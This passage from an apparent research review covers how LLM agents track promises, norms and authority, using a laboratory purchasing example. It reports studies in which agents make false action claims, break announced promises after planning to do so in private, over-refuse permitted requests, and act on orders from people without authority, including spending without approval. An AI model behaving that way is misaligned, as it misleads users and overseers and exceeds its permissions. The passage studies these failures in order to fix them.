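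The laboratory could monitor its approval rule and the Friday promise in the same way. It would still have to record where each duty came from, because the director can change a rule for everyone, while releasing the buying agent from its promise affects only that promise.

### Can software owe anything?

In most of this literature, an agent represents a person or an organisation. Gao and Singh describe contracts between business partners, whose agents then act for them. When the supplier's agent promises delivery, the supplier owes the centrifuge and the laboratory would take any complaint to the supplier, so the software needs no moral sense or money of its own. Whether a particular message binds the supplier depends on the law and on what the supplier authorised its agent to do, so it can't be determined from a record of commitments.

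The buying agent's promise is harder to explain this way, because the laboratory is both its principal and its creditor. The laboratory can't recover its losses from its own software, but it can still judge the agent's work against the promise, and suspend the agent's right to order if the agent breaks too many promises. That is enough for a commitment in Singh's sense, which lacks the moral connotation of an obligation. If an outside company operates the buying agent for the laboratory, their contract may make that company liable for the late centrifuge.

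## Experiments on whether agents keep and release promises correctly

A company that is responsible for its agent's promises will want to know how often they fail. Some fail because the agent has no means of keeping them. Suppose the buying agent tells the laboratory, "I'll check on the order on Thursday morning." The model runs only when the harness calls it, so the agent won't check unless the harness has a scheduler or someone happens to send a message that morning.

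### Promises the agent has no means of keeping

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out the action. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. A program can detect an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it by comparing the promise with the agent's tools, whereas most broken promises become apparent only when the deadline passes.

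A promise can be empty for different reasons:

- In a capability failure, no tool can perform the act. An agent without an email tool says, "I'll email you the summary."
- In a temporal failure, the act falls at a time when the agent isn't running and nothing can start it. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is the usual example.
- In an agentive failure, someone else would have to act, and the agent has no way to pass the task on. It might say that a colleague will call back.

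An agent can also have the right tool and not use it. If it promises a reminder at 9 a.m. but doesn't call the reminder tool in the same turn, Tang and colleagues call the promise unanchored. If it reports "Reminder set" when no reminder exists, it has made a false action claim. A promise to review a file once the user sends it is not empty, because the user's message will start the agent again.

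The benchmark has 293 requests. Of these, 93 ask for a reminder or follow-up. The other 200 are split evenly among four types, which ask the agent to watch for an event, have a person call back, deliver something later, and remember a fact for the next session. Tang and colleagues sent the requests to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in five setups. The table gives the share of responses with an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim when the prompt described a generic assistant and didn't mention whether it would run again.

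| Setup | Tools | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | 45.9% |
| C1 | Basic tools such as a clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| C2 | Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| C3 | Basic tools and a memory that lasts between sessions | 28.8% |
| C4 | Basic tools and tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools. It usually declined or told users how to get the result themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge that labelled every response, including its own.

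The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. Without tools, the small models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. The researchers wrote almost all the memory requests from templates because real chat logs contained hardly any. On requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands, the rate was 26.2%. The judge also tended to flag honest replies as empty promises. After correcting for its disagreements with human annotators, Tang and colleagues put the overall rate at 31.5% or higher.

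The researchers then tried three fixes. The first added a few facts to the prompt, such as that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The second, a "capability card", also gave instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. In the third, a program checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. Each fix can make an agent too cautious, so they also measured over-refusal, which is declining requests the agent could have carried out. The table shows changes in percentage points.

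| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best, although it increased over-refusal more in the setup with memory, by 5.0 points. But the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Rewriting also leaves the tool calls unchanged, so a user who asked for a reminder still doesn't get one, though being told so is better than a false promise. None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler reliably.

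### Remembering to act

To keep a promise, an agent has to remember to act on it at the right moment, an ability psychologists call prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of this ability for language models. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, it chooses an everyday activity and may also select tasks from a menu that includes decoys. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as a clock or inbox. Eleven events during the week cancel, reschedule or otherwise change a task.

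The score combines tasks done on time (TP), actions taken when they were not due (FP) and due tasks that the agent missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 120/161, or 75%.

Averaged over eight models, a plain agent scored 60.0%. An agent that kept its own to-do list scored 62.8%, and one that could turn on periodic prompts to check its surroundings scored 65.1%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 65.1% figure to GPT-5.4, but the detailed results give that model 79.1%.) The to-do list reduced wrong actions from 199 to 134 across the eight runs. With the list, the hit rate on tasks that carried over from one day to another fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, but the week has only seven such tasks, so the difference is four attempts out of 56. No setup got more than half of these tasks right, or more than half of the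 tasks that had changed since the agent first heard of them.

Poor recall explains only part of the problem. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models raise an earlier fact when it becomes important. For example, a user mentions a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later says they have arrived. When asked about such facts directly, leading models answered about 98% of the questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Models were much worse at bringing up the fact unprompted. GPT-4.1 did so 73% of the time in short conversations and 51% of the time at 40,000 tokens.

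GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the needed warning in 98% of short conversations. But when the user had already dealt with the risk, it responded correctly only 44% of the time. In the remaining cases, it gave the warning anyway. Similarly, an agent may remember a promise but overlook a later message that ended it.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a store of pending intentions, each linked to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model decides whether to act, wait or look for more information. The software removes an intention if the user withdraws it, and removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it. On PM-Bench, the store raised GPT-4o's score from 47.8% to 70.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 52.2% to 76.0%, but its version also learned from the scorer's feedback after each simulated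 day, so GPT-4o's gain is better evidence of the store's effect.

In one case, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. The new store dropped the plan, while an ordinary memory system later proposed making the call. However, the new store clears a one-off intention when the agent acts, even if the action fails. It would clear the buying agent's promise of Friday delivery as soon as the agent sent the order.

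### Breaking a promise when it pays

Agents may also remember a promise and break it because they gain by doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six games from economics. The prompt gave the model its own publicly announced action and those of the other players. The model then chose its real action in private.

In one three-player game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three announce that they will contribute everything and do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one secretly contributes nothing while the other two keep their promise, that player keeps five tokens and receives five from the pool. This is 2.5 tokens more than the player would have had by contributing, but the group's total falls from 22.5 to 20.

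Across all the games, the models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with averages ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain from breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain came at the group's expense.

These rates are weak evidence of how agents treat promises they have made themselves, because the researchers assigned the announcements. The researchers also told the models to maximise their payout and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Most models rarely acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so this doesn't show whether they had considered the promise.

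In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The rate of broken promises depended on both the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its promises in a game where agents decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when less than half full.

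Where agents broke the most promises, their private plans had already described breaking the promise in more than 90% of cases. Some agents changed with experience. In a game where diners split the bill, all the Claude agents broke their promises in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds.

Some broken promises hurt no one. In the dining game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and each earned a payoff of about 3. The GPT-5.2 agents broke promises almost as often but ordered the expensive dish, and each earned 2. Interpreting the rate of broken promises therefore requires knowing what the agents did instead.

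Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. Some models treated others' announcements as binding and some did not. The resulting earnings gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The laboratory could face this problem whenever its agent and the supplier's run on different models. With a protocol that specifies which messages create a commitment, both agents would at least know what they are agreeing to. Neither study tested such a protocol or a penalty for breaking a promise.

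### Who may release the agent

The mistakes described so far are making a promise the agent can't keep, and missing or breaking one it can. An agent that serves a whole team can also be wrong about whether it still has to keep a promise. If Alice asks it to book a room and a colleague then tells it not to bother, the agent has to know whether the colleague may cancel Alice's request.

Wei and colleagues call the entitlement to release the agent from a particular promise "standing". For a promise c to a creditor y, the people with standing are:

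St(c) = {y} ∪ {anyone y has named to decide about c} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy allows to release c}

The set belongs to the promise, so a colleague may have standing over one promise and not over the next, whatever their rank.

The researchers tested this in a simulated office chat. In one kind of episode, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room called Maple once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. The script supplies this promise, so every model starts with the same commitment. Other staff chat and ask small questions. Someone then cancels the booking, and later a program announces that the agenda is final. The researchers combined 15 situations, two policies, two delays, eight types of promise and three wordings to get 1,440 episodes. They used the episodes for two types of promise for tuning and reported results on the remaining 1,080.

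Half of the episodes included a written policy that only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it, and that managers had no such right by default. The other half had no policy on cancelling requests. The next table compares the correct response under the written policy with two simpler rules that an agent might follow.

| What happens | Correct response | "Last speaker wins" | "Higher rank wins" |
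|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| A colleague Alice named to decide cancels | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Alice's manager cancels | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Another colleague cancels | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Alice cancels, then another colleague says to go ahead | Drop | Keep | Drop |

An assistant that always follows the last speaker will fail whenever that speaker has no say over the promise. If it follows whoever ranks highest, it will let the manager cancel something that Alice is still counting on, and it will ignore the colleague she put in charge. Some messages should lead the assistant to check before it keeps or drops the promise. If a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, the assistant should ask Alice, and if someone claims that the room is closed, it should find out whether that is true.

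### Two opposite errors

An assistant can carry out a promise after someone with standing has released it, which Wei and colleagues call an override. It can also make an unauthorised release, dropping a promise on the word of someone without standing and without consulting the creditor. Both errors need to be measured, because an agent that never drops a promise would avoid every unauthorised release but would still commit overrides. The results below are for episodes without the written policy. The last column shows how often the models failed to act when nobody had cancelled, which helps distinguish ordinary forgetting from obedience to the wrong person.

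| Model | Override | Unauthorised release | Dropped when nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly erred by keeping promises that had been cancelled. In one transcript, the assistant replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and booked the room a few turns later anyway. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did this, but when a colleague who had no authority to cancel a promise did so directly, they dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when they should have questioned the cancellation. Llama mainly forgot its promises, since it dropped them about as often when nobody had said anything about cancelling. Some of the forgetting came from a flawed task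 that asked the assistant to post an announcement without giving it the text. That task accounted for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% forgetting rate.

Most models did even worse when someone tried to revive a promise that the creditor had cancelled. Five of the six went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs when a colleague without authority told them to, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. But GPT-6.1 Sol gave too much weight to rank. It checked with the creditor in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague reported that she had cancelled, but never when her manager reported it.

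### Which information cured which error

The written policy helped the models that were too obedient. GPT-6.1 Sol's unauthorised releases fell to 1%, and its strict accuracy, which also requires telling the creditor about certain cancellations, rose from 50% to 81%. The policy did little to help the models that forgot cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of released promises, and GPT-6-Luna's override rate rose from 21% to 49%.

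To find out what the models were missing, Wei and colleagues removed the policy and gave them more and more information from the script. First came one sentence of principle, that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only they or someone they name can release it. Next came a note, repeated at every turn, listing the open promise and its creditor. The final version of the note also recorded any valid release. Two models show the pattern:

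| Information given | Gemma: override | Gemma: unauthorised release | GPT-6-Luna: override | GPT-6-Luna: unauthorised release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 19% | 21% | 58% |
| The principle | 46% | 13% | 33% | 55% |
| The promise and its creditor | 74% | 3% | 37% | 19% |
| The same, with valid releases | 32% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

Knowing who the creditor was stopped most unauthorised releases but made overrides more common. Overrides probably increased because the models acted on the note, which still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Recording the release in the note prevented many of these overrides, but Llama's override rate was still 58%. The principle alone worked better for the larger models, cutting GPT-6.1 Sol's unauthorised releases from 28% to 7%.

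Turning on thinking for Gemma reduced its override rate without the policy from 53% to 9%, but unauthorised releases, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 46%. The model kept better track of the conversation but then obeyed whoever had spoken last. A stronger model may therefore still need to learn the office's rule.

### A ledger that the agent keeps

Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep their own ledgers, because outside an experiment nobody supplies an agent with a perfect record. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it made no overrides. One tool added a promise and its creditor, and another changed a promise's status, for example to "released". The harness showed the ledger to the model after every message. The instructions told the model to record every promise and every change, but did not say who was entitled to make a change.

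Without the policy, the ledger nearly ended overrides in most models. The override rate fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to zero for GPT-6-Luna. Llama recorded the releases but often did not act on that record, and its rate fell only from 32% to 24%.

The ledger also preserved mistakes. When someone without standing cancelled a promise, the models recorded a valid release in 42% to 85% of runs. Gemma's unauthorised releases, again after subtracting forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%, and the model consistently followed the wrong entry once it was in the ledger.

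Adding the written policy corrected much of this. The table gives strict accuracy.

| Model | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 40% |

All five models did best with both, but only GPT-6-Luna's gain over the policy alone clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty. Even with the policy, Llama recorded 68% of the invalid cancellations as releases and Qwen3.5-9B recorded 46%. Designers using such models would do better to have ordinary software check who is speaking before a release enters the ledger.

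The experiment is simpler than a working office. The channels were scripted and entirely in English, and only the creditor answered the assistant's questions about a promise. Most results come from a single run of each episode. Both errors remained when the test was repeated on two models with different random seeds and wording, though the wording affected how often the models consulted anyone. The script also wrote the first ledger entry, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would notice that it had made a promise and record it. The false action claims that Tang and colleagues reported are a reason to test this.

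### Keeping the wrong promise

An agent can keep a promise in full and still do the wrong work. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested commitments between pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, but only agent B sees which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and the finished table if A has to make it.

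One agent, the sender, proposes its own steps together with the steps it wants its partner, the receiver, to take. If the two parts fit together, the software creates a pair of commitments:

C(sender, receiver, true, handover)

C(receiver, sender, handover, final result)

The sender commits unconditionally to handing over the materials, and the receiver commits to producing the final result once it has them. Software checks the agents' inventories to confirm the transfer and records it, so the sender's commitment still counts as fulfilled after the receiver has turned the planks into a table.

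The main benefit of these compact proposals was speed. With small models running locally, they cut the median time to reach a commitment by 68.2% compared with free conversation, and agents completed all 128 test tasks either way. With a larger DeepSeek model, agents succeeded in all 768 trials with proposals and in 766 with conversation. These results give no reason to think the proposals made agents more reliable.

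On types of task that the models had not seen in training, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed only to the next step. Committing to several steps also reduced the number of decisions agents made by about a third.

Zhu and colleagues checked separately whether the agents had fulfilled their commitments and whether they had completed the original task. In one test, they deliberately gave the sender the wrong information about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled every one by delivering the product to the right place, but they completed the original task in none of the trials because the wrong agent had done the crafting each time. If the buying agent misreads a request and promises a centrifuge with the wrong rotor, delivering that machine on Friday would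 keep the promise. The laboratory would need to check separately whether the machine matched what the researchers asked for.

The Minecraft agents always worked in pairs, their messages always arrived, and the world around them did not change. No agent had to cancel a commitment midway or decide whether someone else was entitled to end it.

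## One agent that uses all four structures

A single purchase can involve a spending rule, an approver, a supplier with a history and a promise to the laboratory. Gürcan and Challenger propose an architecture in which an agent would consider all four at each decision, but they haven't tested it in an experiment.

### The persona core, the persona state and the stores

The stable Persona Core holds the agent's values, role, boundaries and responsibilities, while the changing Persona State includes the agent's current reading of the situation. Before each decision, the agent updates the state with selected entries from outside stores for memories, norms, relationship models, commitments and facts about the environment.

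The buying agent's core might describe it as a thrifty buyer that never discloses quotes, and its state might record that it is waiting for a third quote on gloves. The norm store might contain 200 purchasing rules, but the model would receive only the three that apply to gloves.

Gürcan and Challenger therefore treat long-term coherence as a property of the whole architecture, so the model doesn't have to remember everything. This would let the laboratory switch to a newer model without losing track of what the agent had promised.

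Gürcan and Challenger place "longer-lived commitments" in the core, although they also propose a commitment store. If the laboratory released the agent from a year-long promise, the software would have to delete the promise from both places. It seems safer to put the rule that the agent keeps its promises in the core and the promises themselves in the store. Gürcan and Challenger also don't list a store for institutional roles. The laboratory could add a register of who holds each role and let the buying agent read it but not edit it.

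### One decision in eight steps

Gürcan and Challenger suggest that an "orchestration layer" could combine several kinds of reasoning, such as rules, planning and a language model, but they don't divide a decision into steps. The cycle below is one way to do that. Code handles the steps that depend on exact records, and the language model handles those that require understanding prose or thinking of options.

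1. Perceive. Code records who sent a message and when, because a sender can claim any identity in the text. The model works out whether the message is a question, an approval, a promise or something else, since people rarely write in fixed formats.
2. Retrieve. Code looks up entries by exact fields, such as the type of act and the price. The model can also search for past events that seem relevant, which a fixed query might not find.
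3. Check roles and powers. Code looks up the sender's current role and whether a counts-as rule gives the message an official effect. The sender's title or tone might sway a model.
4. List live norms and commitments. Code tests conditions about amounts, dates and status. The model judges conditions such as "unless there is a good reason", and code saves the judgment with its reason so that someone can review it.
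5. Deliberate. The model proposes an act, using the persona and the selected entries. Useful options, such as borrowing equipment from a neighbouring laboratory, are hard for a programmer to list in advance.
6. Check the act. Code compares the proposed act with the hard limits. It reads these directly from the store, so a rule that is missing from the prompt still applies. If the act fails the check, the model gets the reason and tries again.
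7. Act. Code sends the message or places the order and checks that it went through, because a model may report an action that never happened.
8. Update the stores. Code records events such as payments and deliveries. The model points out changes that people express in prose, and code checks who is speaking before it accepts a release or a new rule.

Even a short reply needs the last step, because "I'll get that to you tomorrow" is a promise.

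### A purchase without an approver

Suppose a pump fails on Monday. The buying agent expects a replacement to cost about 3,000 euros and promises the laboratory one by Friday. On Wednesday it learns that the only pump that can arrive in time costs 6,000 euros, and that the supplier needs the order by 4 p.m. The approver is away until the following Monday. A senior professor, who is not an approver, writes, "Go ahead and order it."

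An agent with only a persona must rely on its character and the recent messages. The table shows what the agent can learn from these and what each store adds.

| Source | What the buying agent learns | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | It is reliable, thrifty and helpful to staff | Reliability and helpfulness favour ordering, while thrift counts against it |
| Norms | Purchases above 5,000 euros need authorisation before the order | It must not order yet |
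| Institutional roles | The professor can't authorise purchases, but a named deputy can while the approver is away | It should ask the deputy |
| Relationship model | The professor sets research priorities, and the supplier delivered four of its last five orders on time | The pump is probably urgent, but ordering today doesn't guarantee delivery by Friday |
| Commitments | It owes the laboratory a pump by Friday, and the laboratory can release it or agree to a later date | It should warn the laboratory that Friday is at risk |

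An agent given only a persona might still ask for approval, because models' training data includes a good deal about how offices work. But it would have to guess whether this professor can approve this purchase, and the word "reliable" in its persona could make it more likely to place the order.

The promise gives the buying agent a duty to deliver the pump, but not the power to authorise spending. That power comes from a counts-as rule that names the approver role. If a promise could create it, the agent could authorise any purchase by first promising someone the goods. The professor's seniority doesn't create that power either.

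The buying agent should therefore send the deputy a formal request that includes the 4 p.m. deadline. It should also tell the laboratory straight away that the pump costs twice as much as expected, that it has asked for approval and that delivery may be late. An early warning leaves time to borrow a pump or reschedule the experiment. The professor may be able to accept a later delivery even if the laboratory's rules don't let them approve spending.

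If the deputy hasn't replied by 4 p.m., the agent shouldn't place the order. Unless the laboratory agrees to a later date, the promise will be broken on Friday and should be recorded as broken, even if everyone thinks the agent acted correctly. The agent could have avoided breaking its promise by making it conditional on approval, as it did for the centrifuge.

### BOID: settling clashes by a fixed order

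Researchers were designing agents for such clashes long before language models. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) built an agent from four components, one each for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. They listed 15 types of conflict: four within a single component, six between two, four among three and one among all four. For example, a duty to visit a mother-in-law this weekend may conflict with a plan to attend a conference.

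Each component contains rules of the form a ↪ w, meaning "if a, then normally w". The agent starts with a set of observations and applies one rule at a time, adding each conclusion to the set. A rule can apply only if its condition is in the set and the opposite of its conclusion is not. A rule applied earlier can therefore block a later one.

The order of the components determines the type of agent. There are 24 possible orders. In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) consider the six that put beliefs first, which they call realistic. They call agents "stable" if intentions override desires and obligations, "social" if obligations override desires, and "selfish" if desires override obligations.

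The pump purchase could be written with three rules:

Belief: no approval from an approver or deputy ↪ not authorised

Obligation: price above 5,000 euros and not authorised ↪ do not order

Intention: pump due on Friday ↪ order today

In the order B-O-I-D, the agent concludes that the purchase is not authorised and then that it must not order, which blocks its intention to "order today". In the order B-I-O-D, the intention enters the set first and blocks the obligation, so the agent buys the pump without approval. Both agents are "social" because they put obligations before desires, so the label alone does not show whether an agent will follow the approval rule.

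The promise also creates an obligation. If the rule about Friday belongs with the obligations too, the two conflict within one component, and the order of the components can't settle the conflict. The simpler version of BOID handles this by giving every rule its own rank. The full version works out several complete sets of conclusions, and a separate component selects one.

Comparing complete sets lets an agent consider the further duties that each choice creates. Broersen and colleagues illustrate this with a case from earlier work. Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he can't do both. If he isn't going to do Bob's task, he also has a duty to tell Bob. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him could make Al look unreliable, so Al should consider this duty before choosing between the tasks. Similarly, the buying agent should compare "order without approval" with "ask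 the deputy and warn the laboratory", and not just with "wait".

In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) object that the original design leaves the reasons for its priorities implicit. If an agent has promised to meet a friend and passes a drowning child, a designer can rank helping the child above meeting the friend, but the agent has no record of why. Their version adds rules that work backwards from a purpose, such as "in order to save a life, help the child". This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, although someone still has to decide that saving a life matters more than keeping a promise.

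They also discuss wishful thinking. An agent that wants decaf coffee, and believes it can have decaf only if some is available, shouldn't conclude that some is available. A buying agent could make a similar mistake by reasoning that it has to deliver on Friday, that delivery requires approval, and that it therefore already has approval.

Gaertner, Noriega and Sierra, in *Extending the BDI architecture with commitments*, criticise BOID for considering only rankings that put beliefs first and for fixing each agent's ranking. The second criticism is stronger, because a laboratory may want promises to outweigh convenience on most days and safety to outweigh both in an emergency. But it wouldn't want an agent whose desires could override its belief that nobody has approved an order.

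### Two recent designs

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a normative pipeline for agents that learn by trial and error. The pipeline models stakeholders as avatars, which supply arguments about whether a norm applies. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar supplies the argument that taxis are an exception, and the police avatar supplies the counterargument that the exception doesn't hold when there is a parking spot nearby. Software then determines which arguments survive and reports a violation if the agent has broken a norm that still applies.

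The agent learns to estimate each act's future reward and future violations separately. It first keeps the acts with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In the taxi example, stopping on the road to pick up a customer is worth 100 points and driving to the parking spot at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each involves a violation. Driving there legally is worth 60 points at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h. Alcaraz keeps the estimates separate because, if violations only reduced the reward, a large enough reward could outweigh any violation.

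For the pump, suppose there is a 60% chance that the deputy approves in time and that the supplier delivers any order placed today by Friday. The expected violations are:

| Option | Expected violations |
|---|---|
| Order now | 1 (no approval) |
| Wait and tell nobody | 2 (late delivery and failure to report it) |
| Ask the deputy and warn the laboratory | 0.4 (40% chance of late delivery) |

The agent would ask and warn. But if there were no deputy, warning the laboratory and waiting would lead to one violation, as would ordering now. The agent would then choose by reward, which might be higher for ordering. Alcaraz suggests ranking or weighting the norms when they aren't equally important. The laboratory would need to do this, since simply counting violations makes a late pump and unauthorised spending equally bad.

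Alcaraz tested the method in small simulated towns. In the first, a grid of 10 by 10 squares with three norms, the agents soon learned to avoid violations while earning close to the best possible reward. After training, people can switch existing norms on or off if the designer has allowed it, but adding or rewriting a norm requires training the agent again. An agent that reads its norms from a store could follow a new spending limit the same day, though with less assurance that it had learned to comply.

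Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, come closer to combining the four structures with language models. Their agents have beliefs, desires, intentions and memory. Symbolic rules and plans guide each agent, and it can consult a language model when these aren't enough, for example to judge whether a task is feasible. Norms are structured records, and a component called the Normative Reasoner checks them at three points:

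- Before the agent adopts a goal. It would reject or revise a goal that involves storing users' data against a privacy rule.
- When it chooses a plan. It would discard a plan to write secret access keys into the code and look for another.
- While it acts. If a faulty setting caused it to log users' internet addresses, it would detect this and remove them.

The buying agent's goal of getting a pump by Friday would pass the first check. The second check would remove the plan to order on the professor's word and leave the plan to ask the deputy. The agent doesn't have to rank the promise against the approval rule as long as some plan satisfies both. If every plan breaks a norm, the filter leaves the agent with no plan.

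When an agent breaks a commitment, Dam and colleagues' system can create a new commitment that assigns the work to someone else or refers it to a person. This would come too late for the pump, because the laboratory needs a duty that takes effect on Wednesday, when the delay becomes likely. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents but have not yet run their planned experiments, including those on norms and commitments in teams.

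### What the stores cost

An entry can become stale when the facts behind it change. Gaertner and colleagues ask what should happen to an intention that an agent formed because of a belief it no longer holds. If the buying agent plans to ask the deputy because the approver is away, the plan may need to change when the approver comes back early. A store that rejects anything inconsistent with its contents would keep "the approver is away" and reject the correction. More sophisticated systems can revise earlier entries. Saving the reason for each entry helps with this, because software can then find everything that depended on the old fact.

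Other entries are wrong from the start, particularly when a model translates prose into a record. In an example from Dam and colleagues, a team leader tells a coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours" (a pull request is a proposed code change). The system records a commitment to review the request within 24 hours if the agent has submitted it. This leaves unclear whether the 24 hours start when the leader speaks or when the agent submits the request. An agent may then follow a bad record, as some did with the invalid releases in Wei and colleagues' ledger experiment.

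Retrieval can also miss a rule that is in force. A search for text similar to "pump needed by Friday" may not find "purchases above 5,000 euros require authorisation", because the two have almost no words in common. If a decision depends on six entries and a search finds each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all six only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The cycle above therefore looks up rules by exact fields and checks the final act against the store itself.

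Copying more entries into the prompt reduces the risk of missing one, but makes each model call more expensive and can distract the model. A system with outside stores can still keep its prompts short. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskWeave, a framework that gives agents explicit roles, limits who can delegate to whom and keeps plans and results in outside memory. On a shared set of 26 tasks, TaskWeave used about 30,000 tokens of prompt text, compared with 465,000 for Magentic-One and between 16,000 and 56,000 for the five other frameworks. The tasks tested how much realistic company data each framework generated, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the shorter prompts contained the right rules.

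External memory didn't make up for a weak model either. In a simulated year at a software company with 15 agents, TaskWeave met 87% of its weekly checkpoints on time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 58% with GLM-4-Flash. For monthly goals, the on-time rate with Gemini was 82%, while GLM produced no plans structured enough to score. Newer models would probably do better than these old ones, but a model has to write usable plans and records before external memory can help.

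Finally, different agents' stores can disagree. The buying agent's copy of the role register may list a deputy whose cover ended yesterday. For roles and norms, the laboratory can name one official register and have agents consult it before spending money. It cannot do this for promises to and from a supplier, which keeps its own records, so the two sides need rules for messages that cross in transit. Two agents' relationship models can also differ without either being wrong.

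### Testing the structures by removing them

Experiments are needed to test whether the benefits of the four structures outweigh these drawbacks. To make such experiments comparable, Gürcan and Challenger call for shared sets of artificial personas that vary one feature at a time. Zhu and colleagues' main comparisons are between complete frameworks, so they don't show how much TaskWeave's roles or its memory contributed.

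A fair test would start with an agent that has a persona and all four structures, then remove one structure at a time. For each structure, the test needs pairs of cases that differ in a single fact that changes whether the agent should act. An agent that always refuses to act, or always goes ahead, will then get half the cases wrong.

| Structure removed | Pair of cases | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|
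| Norms | The pump costs 4,900 or 6,000 euros | Ordering the expensive pump without approval, or holding up the cheap one |
| Institutional roles | The go-ahead comes from the deputy or the professor | Accepting an invalid approval, or rejecting a valid one |
| Relationship model | The supplier was late once or four times in five orders | Ignoring a poor record, or distrusting a good one |
| Commitments | The laboratory has or hasn't released the agent | Buying an unwanted pump, or dropping a live promise |

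When a store is removed, the facts it held should still appear somewhere in the agent's earlier messages, as they would in a real office. If the agent has never seen who the deputy is, the test shows only that it lacks information it was never given. The versions also need the same model and prompts of similar length, with neutral text in place of the missing entries. Otherwise, a shorter prompt might improve the agent's performance and hide the effect of losing a store.

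If a hard limit in the payment system blocks every unauthorised order, no version of the agent can complete one, and the norms in its prompt will seem useless. The experimenters should therefore count attempted unauthorised orders as well as completed ones, and run the test with and without the limit.

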